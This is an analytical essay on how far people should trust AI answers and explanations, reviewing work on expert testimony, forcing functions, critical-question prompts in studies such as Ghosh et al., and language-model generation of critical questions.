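### What a convincing explanation adds

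The same calculation applies to the reasons the assistant gives for its answer. The engineer has already counted the "yes", so she now needs to compare how often a correct "yes" comes with reasons this convincing and how often an incorrect one does. If the assistant can write equally convincing reasons in both cases, the ratio is 1, and her belief should stay at 0.75 however convincing she finds them.

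Real systems may not be equally persuasive for truths and falsehoods, and the success rates from the experiment with GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how much a belief should change. Human advisors persuaded people of truths 65% of the time and of falsehoods 33% of the time, a ratio of about 2, so being persuaded by one should raise a person's probability for a claim from 0.5 to 0.66. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%, a ratio of 1.24, which should raise it only to 0.55. These rates are averages over many people and questions, and the difference between the two kinds of advisor is uncertain. Still, on these figures, being persuaded by GPT-5 gives a person little reason to change their mind.

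That applies to the feeling of being convinced, but a reader who checks the content can do better. Three of the twelve wrong explanations from the fictional assistant Theta contradicted themselves. Suppose explanations of right answers never did. Then a reader who found a contradiction would know the answer was wrong. If she looked and found none, the ratio would be 1 / 0.75, or 1.33, and her belief would rise from 0.75 to 0.8. Passing this check is weak evidence because most wrong explanations pass it too.

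She needs the assistant's ratio only for what she takes on trust, such as the strength of the steel, and not for steps she can check completely, such as the bending calculation.

### Whether expert opinion is weak evidence

Some philosophers doubt that even a human expert's word has a likelihood ratio much above 1. Mizrahi's *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak* (2016) restates an argument he first published in 2013. He argues that an argument from expert opinion is weak unless the expert's saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true, and that research on experts shows it doesn't.

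He cites one study in which clinical neuropsychologists failed to detect adolescents who were faking brain damage, although the adolescents had been told little more than to be convincing. In another, experts were worse than non-experts at predicting how beginners would do at tasks such as assembling a Lego set.

Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, replies that people who do no better than a coin toss are not experts, even if others take them for experts. He admits that this could make it impossible to test expertise empirically. Mizrahi also objects that if every expert who fails a study stops counting as an expert, no study can show that experts are unreliable. Seidel also argues that the evidence comes from fields where reliable judgements are unusually hard to make. Mizrahi answers that Seidel never says what makes those fields special, and that the studies include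 diagnoses and decisions as well as predictions.

Seidel's most awkward objection is that Mizrahi himself relies on experts, the researchers who ran the studies. Mizrahi says he trusts their procedure, not their judgement. He accepts a result because a properly conducted experiment produced it, whoever ran it. The distinction is real, but a reader who never saw the experiment still has to take somebody's word that it was done properly.

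Walton objects that Mizrahi leaves out the premises that the critical questions add. Mizrahi replies that the scheme, however many premises it has, still assumes that an expert's judgement is evidence, and that nobody has justified this assumption. Mizrahi also argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* (2018) that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. That doesn't show that an expert's word is as weak as a novice's, since two people with the same biases can know very different amounts.

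Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Mizrahi counts something as an argument from expert opinion only if the expert's say-so is the sole reason to accept the claim. If the expert has evidence, or other experts agree, he calls it a different kind of argument. Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, objects that this definition excludes every strong case, which reduces Mizrahi's thesis to the claim that weak arguments from expert opinion are weak. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, thinks Mizrahi uses "opinion" to mean risky predictions and should say so in his conclusion.

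Hinton also questions the comparison with chance. He suggests that if 100 economists estimated next year's growth in the UK, their answers would differ by no more than about two percentage points, much less than random guesses would. He would rather compare a professor of economics with a layperson who reads the financial press. Mizrahi, in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (2019), argues that the two comparisons amount to the same thing, because novices guess, and a guesser is right half the time. That seems wrong, because someone who reads the financial press isn't guessing, and guessers are right half the time only on questions with two equally likely answers. If professors and lay readers were both right 80% of the time on such questions, the word of either would be good evidence, even though the professors did no better.

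Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, attacks Mizrahi's first premise instead. Botting argues that an expert who says something may well be true gives a listener good reason to think it may well be true, and that the argument doesn't fail just because the listener can't be sure. Testimony can't justify a stronger attitude than the expert expressed, a rule Botting calls doubt-preservation. Mizrahi replies that Botting has confused how firmly someone believes a conclusion with how well the premises support it. Botting's rule is a sensible warning against turning an AI system's "probably" into a "yes". But it is incomplete when there are several sources, because two independent reports that each justify a confidence of 0.75 can together justify 0.9.

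He also describes an argument from a source's track record. If most of what a source says about a subject is correct, a new claim it makes about that subject is probably correct too. Mizrahi grants that this argument would be strong for a source with such a record, but he denies that anyone has established one for human experts.

A firm can try to measure how accurate an AI system is at a particular task. Whether the system's word is weak evidence then depends on that system and that task, and studies of neuropsychologists don't settle it. Mizrahi himself cites evidence that fixed decision procedures are more accurate than expert judgement, and a tested system that does a single job has much in common with such a procedure.

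The premise should be that the system's record shows it says "yes" more often when "yes" is right than when it is wrong, rather than that most of what it says is correct. The assistant that approved all 100 beams was right about 80% of them, but its approval is no evidence about any one beam because it approved the good and bad ones alike.

### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Now suppose the system's record is excellent, and better than the engineer's. Lange describes two views on whether she should still consult her own judgement. On the first, which he calls AI preemptionism, the system's output replaces her reasons. On the second, the total evidence view, she weighs the output as one more reason alongside hers.

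The case for replacing one's own judgement with a source's is the track-record argument, which Lange takes from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If a source is reliably better than a person, that person will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in their own judgement can only make them less accurate.

Suppose the assistant is right about 90% of beams and she is right about 70%, with independent errors. Out of 100 beams, both are right about 63, only the assistant is right about 27, only she is right about 7, and both are wrong about 3. If she always follows the assistant, she gets 90 right. If she follows her own view in half of their disagreements, she gets 80 right, so her judgement makes the result worse, which is consistent with the argument.

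On the evidence, the engineer should follow the assistant every time they disagree, as preemptionism recommends, because it is right in 27 of those 34 cases. Her own view still helps her judge how sure to be. The answer is right about 95% of the time when they agree, but the assistant is right only about 79% of the time when they disagree. If the firm can afford to test a third of the beams, it should test the 34 on which they disagree, which she could not identify if she had discarded her own judgement. Testing them would correct 7 errors and bring the number of correct answers to 97.

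Giving one's own judgement too much weight is a real danger, and the track-record argument counts against it. Most of the people who predicted incomes and course results would have done at least as well by copying the AI, whereas the students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations of law school admission questions did better on average than the AI alone. The total evidence view is right in both cases about what an ideal reasoner would do, but a person who can't tell when she knows better than the AI may do best to follow a simple rule of deferring to it.

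Lange's own proposal is close to such a rule. The user defers to a system with a proven advantage unless one of four things is true:

- the claim lies outside the field in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

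The first three correspond roughly to Walton's questions about field, trustworthiness and consistency. The fourth is about what the user knows, which Walton's list doesn't cover, and it most often justifies overruling a better source. If the engineer has measured the bolt holes and never told the assistant about them, the assistant's record on intact beams is no reason to ignore the holes. A vague feeling that the beam looks thin doesn't justify overruling the assistant, because it already had the dimensions.

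When none of the four exceptions applies, Lange says the user defers, so in ordinary cases his view has the same result as preemptionism. But he rejects preemptionism, partly because authorities overlook things and partly because a user who drops her own reasons may get none in return from a system that can't explain its output. He adds that few current systems meet his standard for an authority, which requires sustained accuracy in the system's field and some way for users to notice when an exception applies.

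He also worries that experts who always defer will lose their skill, though he offers no measurements of this. In the example, if the engineer's accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, the assistant would be right 90% of the time whether or not she agreed with it, so her disagreement would no longer help the firm decide which beams to test.

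## Whether asking critical questions improves human judgement

A list of critical questions might help the engineer reject unsafe beams, or it might only slow her down and make her feel thorough. Education researchers have tested Walton's questions on pupils and students, but mostly to see whether the questions improve their writing and discussion. AI researchers have tested other ways of getting people to reconsider an answer, a few of which resemble critical questions.

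### Critical questions in classrooms

The most direct test of the expert-opinion questions took place in history lessons. Wissinger (2012), in *Using Argumentative Discussions to Enhance the Written Arguments of Middle School Students*, randomly assigned 151 American pupils to one of two versions of a three-week course. All the pupils read original documents about three historical controversies, discussed them in small groups and wrote essays. One group also learned the schemes for argument from expert opinion and argument from consequences, and asked the matching critical questions in their discussions, while the other group used a traditional set of questions.

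Pupils who used the critical questions knew more of the history afterwards. Their essays also scored higher for historical thinking, which covered the use of evidence and context, writing from an author's perspective, and rebuttals. The two groups did not differ significantly in reading comprehension or in the length and overall quality of their essays. Both groups had discussions and questions to answer, so the differences probably came from the type of question. However, the effective sample is smaller than the number of pupils, because they worked together and Wissinger compared the averages of 12 small groups with those of 12 others.

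A pupil who writes a rebuttal has thought of an objection to an argument. The engineer needs to do this too, but she also has to know when an argument is good enough to accept. Wissinger did not measure whether pupils believed the reliable documents and doubted the others.

*Teaching critical questions about argumentation through the revising process* (Song and Ferretti, 2013) also judged critical questions by their effect on students' writing. It compared three groups of college students, one of which learned to revise essays by asking and answering critical questions. These students questioned their own arguments, which is a different task from questioning someone else's.

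*Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (Nussbaum, Dove and colleagues, 2018) examines whether students keep asking critical questions once they no longer have the list. Three classes in an undergraduate seminar prepared for discussions of issues such as drug legalisation by filling in a V-shaped diagram, with opposing arguments on either side and a conclusion at the bottom. In two of the classes, the diagram also included a box of critical questions about arguments from consequences. Over time, students in those two classes wrote more refutations related to the questions than students in the third. They also wrote more of these refutations in an in-class essay without prompts. They did not do so in a course paper about whistleblowing, though they mentioned moral principles more explicitly in it. This was a quasi-experiment with a single comparison class, so some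 other difference between the classes could explain part of the result.

The mixed result for transfer matters because most AI explanations come without a list of critical questions. An engineer who practised the questions on a training course might use them the next day but forget them by the time she writes a report on another subject.

In *Let me critically question this!*, Mayweg-Paus, Thiebach and Jucks (2016) trained some students individually in critical questioning before they discussed a scientific issue with a partner. Trained students questioned their partners more critically and argued better afterwards than untrained ones, but their gain on a general measure of critical thinking was marginal. The comparison group had no training of any kind, so the benefit could have come partly from extra instruction.

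The other study, *Looking for Arguments to Promote Critical Thinking in Secondary Education Students* (2022), included questions about sources. Thirty-eight pupils aged 15 and 16 near Barcelona read one article in favour of teaching boys and girls separately and one against it. They wrote an essay, discussed the articles in pairs and rewrote the essay. Nine of the 19 pairs had a list of questions about what the main arguments were, which institution was behind each one and whether the article explained its data well. Pupils with the list used an average of 1.63 arguments in favour and 2.47 against in their second essays, compared with 1.1 and 2 for the others, but neither difference was statistically significant.

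The number of arguments a pupil used is an odd measure of success here. The arguments in favour came from organisations, some of which promoted separate schooling, while those against came from university research. A pupil who asked who was behind each argument, and took the answer seriously, might reasonably have used fewer of those in favour.

Nussbaum, Van Winkle and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Science Instruction beyond the CER*, worked with six middle school science teachers and surveyed their pupils at the start and end of the school year. The pupils seemed to become more confident about criticising arguments. Their confidence could have risen for many reasons over a school year, however, and it does not show that their criticisms were correct. Only four of the teachers felt confident and skilled enough to use critical questions in their lessons, which suggests that the method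 is harder to learn than a short list of questions makes it seem.

Song, Chao and Attali (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of a Scaffolding Design on Students' Argument Critique Skills*, measured whether pupils could find bad reasoning. They asked 472 American pupils to criticise a letter that contained several fallacies, such as a sweeping conclusion drawn from one family's habits. In an earlier study, 83% of eighth graders had failed to write a good critique of such a letter. Some pupils in the new study first answered seven multiple-choice questions, most of which asked them to pick the correct explanation of a reasoning error. This exercise led to slightly better critiques on one of the two topics and made no difference on the other. Pupils scored less than half marks on the exercise, so many may not have learned what it was supposed to teach.

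That exercise taught pupils to recognise fallacies, which is closer to the older textbook approach than to Walton's. Song and colleagues describe the critical questions for an argument from example, including whether the example is true, relevant and typical, but they did not give pupils these questions as an aid. They also scored pupils on the problems they found and explained, without testing whether pupils could recognise a good argument, so a pupil who distrusted every argument would have an advantage.

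### Interrupting the user

Research on AI advice also uses cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make users think about a task before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist, or a rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis, can prevent a hasty decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They found that forcing functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but users tended to find the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

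Later accounts disagree about what those designs asked people to do. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes forcing functions that withhold information or make users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, mention making users choose whether to view the AI's suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) say users had to consider why the suggestion might be wrong, which would be much closer to a critical question. On the other two accounts, the experiment tested the effect of interrupting people without telling them what to look for.

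An interruption can still help. If the engineer writes down her own view of each beam before she sees the assistant's, she will know which beams they disagree about and can have those tested. But she gains little if she has no view of her own about something, such as the strength of old steel.

Later tests of forcing functions have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* reports that three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. They did particularly badly with people who had a low "need for cognition", meaning they do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Those people may need help most. In another experiment it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the whole solution. That fits the result with law school admission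 questions, where people caught more errors when the explanation gave them something to check.

### Questions and critiques in place of explanations

In *Don't just tell me, ask me*, Danry and colleagues (2023) kept the content of an explanation but worded it as a question. For the beam, an ordinary explanation might be "The beam is sound because it held up a roof for forty years." Worded as a question, it would be "The beam held up a roof for forty years. Does it follow that it can hold up a workshop floor?" They found that people judged logic more accurately with questions than with explanations that stated a cause.

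The second wording gives the engineer a critical question when she needs it, but someone has to choose which step to ask about. A question about the roof would help her. Asking whether 20 × 6² / 8 equals 90 would waste her time and might reassure her, since the answer is yes.

In *It makes you think*, a later group at Microsoft (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tried criticism instead of questions. They studied 24 people using AI to draw up shortlists, such as job applicants to interview. A language model suggested factors for ranking the candidates. Some participants also saw a "provocation" beside each suggestion, a one- or two-sentence warning about its risks, biases, limitations or alternatives. If the model suggested ranking applicants by years of experience, for example, the provocation might be that this would penalise people who had taken time off to raise children.

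The idea came partly from earlier research on learning with computers, in which readers who were regularly asked questions, such as what image they had formed from the text, showed a lasting improvement in comprehension. Drosos and colleagues wanted to know whether something similar would help professionals working with AI. They found signs of critical thinking in people who saw provocations, and concluded that the effect depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much the user knew, whether she could act on the warning and whether she felt responsible for the result.

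The study was designed to examine how people experienced provocations, and it does not show that they made better choices. Mistakes would be hard to count because a shortlist rarely has a single correct answer. Unlike a critical question, a provocation gives the user a ready-made objection. If the objection is wrong, she may drop a good suggestion. She also has two pieces of AI text to judge, and if she knows too little to assess the suggestion, she may not be able to assess the objection either.

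*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer et al., 2025) proposes a classification of Socratic questions, which prompt a person to examine the reasons for a belief, for use when people make decisions with a machine's help. The classification could give designers more questions to choose from than Walton's six, but they would still need an experiment to find out which ones lead to fewer mistakes.

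### Asking what an AI plan assumes

Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a larger sample. Many AI systems now show the user a plan before carrying out a request, and the user can approve it or ask for changes. The researchers tested whether questions about the plan would help people notice that it was wrong.

They recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States, who each reviewed AI help with five writing tasks. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft that followed it. Two tasks, a short library notice and a persuasive essay, had no planted errors. The other three plans each had one, and the draft carried it over:

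- an unsuitable step in a plan for analysing reviews of an app
- a missing step in a plan for tidying up the minutes of a council meeting
- irrelevant steps in a plan for summarising a news article

Participants read the plan and draft, then rated how ready both were to use. One group then had to choose at least one step of the plan and identify an assumption the AI had made in it, either by picking from a few options written by GPT-4o or by writing their own. A second group had to choose the most critical step and think about what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge whether each person had found the error, missed it or objected to work that had no error.

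The exercise about assumptions is the closest of these to Walton's method. An argument's unstated assumptions are premises, and naming one is the first step towards checking it. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start. After reading a prompt about assumptions, they noticed that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that was not in the source material. The engineer would make the same discovery if she asked what the assistant had assumed about the grade of her steel.

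People who answered the assumptions prompt missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if prompt missed the most. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance between groups (p = 0.008); the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the group with no prompt. The tests therefore show only that the assumptions prompt worked better than the what-if prompt, which may have been slightly harmful. Ghosh and colleagues write that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", which a reader could easily take to mean that it worked better than no prompt.

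One reason to be less certain even about that comparison is that the test appears to have counted each person's three responses to faulty plans as if they came from three different people. The reported test statistic, 10.25, and effect size, 0.19, imply a sample of about 284 (10.25 / 0.19²), but the two groups had only 95 members in total, who gave 285 responses. Someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss the next, so these responses contain less information than 285 independent ones would.

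People also dropped out unevenly. The researchers assigned participants to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at almost the same size, but 60 people finished without a prompt and only 45 finished with the assumptions prompt. If the 15 or so missing people were less patient than the rest, the assumptions group would look more careful than it should. Effort alone can't explain the uneven dropout, because 59 people finished with both prompts, and they had the most to do.

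### A model that seems to run backwards

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for repeated responses and for differences between people and tasks. Taken at face value, its result contradicts their main conclusion. In this model, the odds that a person's feedback was accurate were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002).

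The table compares the simple results with the model's estimates. The last column subtracts each estimate from 100%.

| Prompt | People | Rank for accuracy in the simple results | Accuracy according to the model | Accuracy if the model's outcome is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 59 | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 60 | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 50 | 4 | 58% | 42% |

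The model reverses the order of both the four groups and the two kinds of task compared with the simple results. In the simple results, people were less accurate on the three tasks with errors than on the two without, but in the model they were more accurate on them. Allowing for differences between people can change an estimate, but it is hard to see how it could reverse the order of the tasks, since every participant did all five.

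The researchers most likely coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicts inaccurate feedback. Their commentary suggests this, because they define the outcome as a correct response but interpret the low figure for the assumptions prompt as a reduced chance of a wrong answer. They also describe the model as consistent with the simple results. Reversing the outcome would mean that more open-minded people gave more accurate feedback, which is easier to believe than the opposite. It would also mean that people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly less accurate, which fits this explanation less well, although that result could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

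Another pair of figures is inconsistent. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers report p = 0.33 for the difference between the assumptions prompt and no prompt. Four groups make six possible pairs, and even the crude correction of multiplying 0.002 by six gives only about 0.01. The researchers also report a lower value, p = 0.06, for the much smaller difference between the assumptions prompt and both prompts. Some of these values may belong to other comparisons.

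If the outcome is reversed, the odds of accurate feedback were about 1 / 0.45 = 2.2 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt, which would be a large benefit. If the model is correct as printed, the prompt lowered those odds. The simple comparison found no significant difference. The experiment therefore supports the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt, and gives some reason to hope that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Ghosh and colleagues could probably settle the second point by checking how they coded the outcome.

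It makes sense that the what-if prompt would do worse. They suggest that it is hard to imagine a change to one step and follow its consequences through the rest of the plan. The question is also less useful for finding errors. By asking what would happen if the bending calculation were wrong, the engineer learns that the calculation matters, but not whether it is right.

Both prompts did help in that interviewees who had hardly looked at the source material often went back to it to answer. If critical questions improve judgement, this may be how, since most of the good answers to the engineer's questions are in documents and test results that she has to read.

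### Time, effort and good answers rejected

The assumptions prompt was not much of a burden. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental workload between the four groups, and participants rated the assumptions prompt as less demanding than the two prompts together. They found the pair more helpful than either prompt alone, though it did not detectably improve their feedback. A product team that chose designs by user preference would have picked the longest one here and rejected the ones that worked best in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

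Reports of users' preferences can also be unreliable. Ghosh and colleagues say that users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the difference in ratings was not significant. Of the 12 people interviewed, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt. One interviewee called the assumptions prompt more annoying than helpful. Such complaints tended to come up when the AI's reasoning was already clear.

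As with the laboratory test, whether the questions are worth the time depends on the stakes. If the six questions take the engineer ten minutes and her time costs £60 an hour, each use of the list costs £10. The earlier example assumed a one-in-ten chance of a wrong answer and a £50,000 loss from accepting it. With those figures, the list pays for itself if it catches more than one in every 500 wrong answers, since 0.1 × 0.002 × £50,000 = £10.

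The questions could also make her reject good answers. Suppose that without the list she accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and with it she accepts 64% and 40%. She makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but the likelihood ratio is 1.6 in both cases, and she could have got the same result by randomly rejecting a fifth of the answers she accepted without the list.

Ghosh and colleagues found little sign that prompts made people object more often to error-free work. Such objections were most common without a prompt and least common with the assumptions prompt, though none of the differences was significant. But only two of the five tasks were free of planted errors, and one was a 45-word library notice that gave people little to object to. Real assistants are often right much more than two-fifths of the time, so even a small rise in mistaken objections could affect many good answers.

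Completing the list can also give people false confidence. Drosos and colleagues mention research in which a chatbot helped scientists think more critically about the risks of their work but could also give them a false sense of due diligence. The engineer might mark all six questions "checked" after reading the assistant's own replies, and then install the beam with more confidence than before.

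### The trial nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have given people the full set of expert-opinion questions and measured whether this improved their judgement of AI explanations. Wissinger used the questions without AI, and Ghosh and colleagues used AI with a different question. A direct trial would not be especially difficult to run.

Participants would judge 20 AI answers, ten right and ten wrong, each with an explanation, without being told which were right. Each answer would come with a folder they could choose to open, including the cited sources, the system's record on similar cases and any measurements. Without the folder, the trial would test only whether people can guess the answers to the critical questions. For some cases, the folder should lack the crucial document, and participants should be able to request more evidence at a cost, as the engineer can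 with a laboratory test.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would see only the answers and explanations. The second would also have to spend a few minutes on each answer considering whether it might be wrong. The third would spend the same time on the six questions, restated for an AI system. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit would come from slowing down, and any interruption would work. The third group would have to do better than the second to show that the questions themselves help.

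If the error in every wrong answer matched one of the six questions, the trial would favour the list. Some answers should fail because of an invented source, some because the system is weak at that task and some because the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Others should fail in ways that the list doesn't mention, as Margolis's argument about the Getty kouros did, to test whether people with a list stop looking for errors once they reach the end of it.

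Researchers would also want to know what people would have answered without AI. Asking participants for their own answers first would act as a forcing function, a step that prompts people to think for themselves, and could make the effect of the critical questions harder to isolate. A separate group could answer the same test questions without AI. This would show how people do on average on each question, but not what each participant would have answered alone.

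The main result would be the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, reported separately. Suppose people without the list accept half of the wrong answers, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. If all the responses were independent, each group would need

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385

responses to wrong answers. Ten responses from one person are not independent, however. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many, or about 1,080 responses from 108 people. The three groups would have 324 members between them, about as many as Marusich and colleagues recruited for their experiment with persuasive explanations. A smaller effect would take many more people. A fall to 45%, for example, would need about four times as many.

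A few weeks later, the same participants should judge a new set of answers without the list of questions on the screen. Nussbaum and colleagues' seminar students used the questions in one essay but not in another piece of work, and an engineer who uses several assistants can't count on all of them to show the questions.

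## Having language models write the critical questions

If the assistant doesn't show the engineer any critical questions, she could ask a language model to write some. This should be easier than giving good advice, because the model would only have to identify what she should find out, not determine whether her steel is strong enough. But in published tests, models wrote many unhelpful questions.

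### Filling in a template or asking directly

One method uses Walton's schemes as templates. Take the earlier claim that welding plates over the beam's bolt holes will restore its strength. A program would take four steps:

1. Classify this as an argument from cause to effect.
2. Pick out the cause (someone welds plates over the holes) and the effect (the beam regains its strength).
3. Insert them into the scheme's standard questions, such as "How strong is the generalisation that if someone welds plates over the holes, the beam regains its strength?"
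4. Correct any awkward grammar.

The alternative is to give a language model the explanation and ask it to write the critical questions. Nobody has to identify the argument's scheme first, but the model may leave out a standard question.

Templates are little use if the program picks the wrong scheme. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025), in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, trained the language model RoBERTa to sort arguments into 20 schemes. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model mislabels or misses cases. It scored 99.2 on arguments written out in textbook form, but 1.0 on arguments from real debates. After they merged the schemes into eight groups and trained it on some debate arguments, its score on real debates rose to 44.8. Real speakers leave out premises. For example, one said that "we" had to embed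 "our" successes, so there was still work to do, and the model had to recognise this as an argument from waste.

AI explanations usually spell out more of their reasoning than that, and newer models seem to recognise schemes well in clear prose. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, asked models which fallacy, if any, an argument contained. Some of the arguments were sound but used the same scheme as a fallacy, as when someone cites a real expert. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 37.6% of these, compared with 24.1% of the sound arguments in an existing test. Its wrong labels tended to match the scheme the argument used, so it had recognised the scheme but misjudged whether the argument used it well. This gap was much smaller than for classifiers trained to detect fallacies, and it reversed when the researchers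 asked only whether the argument was fallacious. The models also had to answer without reasoning at length first. A current model can probably choose the right template for a clearly written explanation, but it may not be able to tell whether the explanation is good.

### The first comparison

*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) introduced the task and tried both methods on 21 passages from American election debates and the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. Other researchers had already labelled the schemes in these passages, so the study did not test scheme classification. Filling in the templates by hand gave 129 questions about 51 arguments, and the researchers had to correct the wording of 39% of the questions. Two open models, Llama-2 and Zephyr, wrote another 495.

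The researchers called a question valid if its answer could make the argument less acceptable. First they removed 187 of the models' questions as irrelevant to the passage:

- 66 were so general that someone could ask them about any argument
- 50 introduced ideas that were not in the passage
- 46 criticised claims that the speaker had not made
- 25 had other faults, and many of these were not questions at all

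The answers to many of the remaining questions could not have weakened the argument. Only 137 of the 495 questions, or 28%, counted as relevant and valid. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not test 117 relevant questions that didn't match any labelled argument. Including a definition of a critical question in the models' instructions did not reliably help. Zephyr's share of relevant questions fell from 68% to 29% with the definition, mostly because it produced more generic ones.

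The two methods found different weaknesses. The models wrote 207 valid questions, counting a question once for each argument it applied to, and only 52 matched a template question. About 16% of the models' valid questions were about the meaning of a term, which no template covered. But few were about exceptions (3%, against 18% of the template questions) or the reliability of a source (3% against 11%). The gap in questions about sources matters for the engineer, because the assistant is her only source for the strength of her steel.

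### A larger dataset and a competition

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, a later paper by the same researchers, introduced a dataset of 220 passages and 4,976 questions, some from templates and some from a model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question "useful", "unhelpful" (valid but unlikely to challenge the argument) or "invalid". Invalid questions included generic ones and those that only tested reading comprehension. In a trial, two annotators reached an agreement score of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so even specialists often disagreed about which questions were useful.

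In the test, a system writes three questions for each of 34 passages. A program gives each question the label of the most similar one in the dataset, and the system's score is the percentage labeled useful. The researchers tested 11 models with simple instructions. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 56.7% across three versions of this scoring. Many of its questions were about what evidence supported a claim, but it was fairly good at choosing which claim to question.

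Thirteen teams took the same test in a competition at the ArgMining 2025 workshop. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, report a winning score of 67.6%, or 69 useful questions out of 102. The runner-up had 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Automatic scoring had given the winner only 50.0% and the runner-up 61.8%, because many of the winner's good questions didn't resemble any in the dataset. The winner moved into first place only after the organisers labelled those questions by hand.

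*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which split the work between a question writer and a judge. The writer produced eight candidate questions for each passage, four with argumentation schemes in its instructions and four without. The judge then chose three, with instructions to treat repetition among the candidates as a sign of importance. The researchers developed this design with small open models, but the winning entry used OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles.

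Choosing good questions turned out to be harder than writing them. In an earlier test with the small models, a perfect judge could have chosen a set in which 93.5% of the questions were useful. The actual judge managed 59.3%, and random choice 55.9%. Similarly, *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* found that when models had to label questions without any labelled examples to match them against, their agreement with people never rose above 0.1. If a model gave the engineer eight questions, three of them good, she would have the same difficulty picking out the good ones.

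### Whether the schemes helped

Three of the top four teams reported that argumentation schemes improved their questions. Favero and colleagues compared several ways of using them with the small models:

| Instructions to the question writer | Useful questions after judging |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All relevant schemes together | 56.5% |
| Each scheme separately | 51.6% |
| One set of questions with schemes and one without | 62.4% |

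Instructions that included argumentation schemes did not improve the results on their own, but combining their questions with questions from instructions without schemes did. The combination also gave the judge twice as many questions to choose from, which may explain the improvement, although adding more questions did not help in another test. Of the questions the judge chose, 81% came from the instructions with schemes.

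Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025), in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, stayed closest to the theory, with a system that had a model fill in the scheme's template, write questions from it and rank them. The system came fourth with 58.8%, but its questions were among the least varied, and it did poorly on arguments from expert opinion, the scheme that matters most here. Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues (2025), in *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025*, dropped schemes from their system because the schemes made the questions rigid, although scores in their preliminary tests were no lower with schemes than without. StateCloud, which came third, reported that the choice of model mattered much more than the wording of the instructions.

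Systems also failed in ways that no template would prevent. In one very short passage, Hillary Clinton discussed a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing details. In another, the debate moderator accused Donald Trump of lying, and many systems wrote questions for Trump instead of questioning the accusation. Kanadan and colleagues found that short passages often led to generic questions, which could be a problem for AI explanations that are only two or three sentences long.

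### Developments in 2026

These scores are for models from 2025, and there seem to be no published results on the same test for the leading models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. HiTZ's *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard* accepts new entries, but it counts any question without a close match in the dataset as invalid. This could penalise a model for writing a new question, though that is less likely now that the dataset has about 70 questions for each test passage.

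Research has moved towards generating critical questions for particular uses. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes training a model to ask critical questions about research. Training it to imitate examples brought no improvement, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, with a second model trained on human preferences to reward good questions. In *CRITICS*, Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues (2026) plan to generate questions for science lessons in Basque, French, German and Lithuanian. They still call the task largely unexplored.

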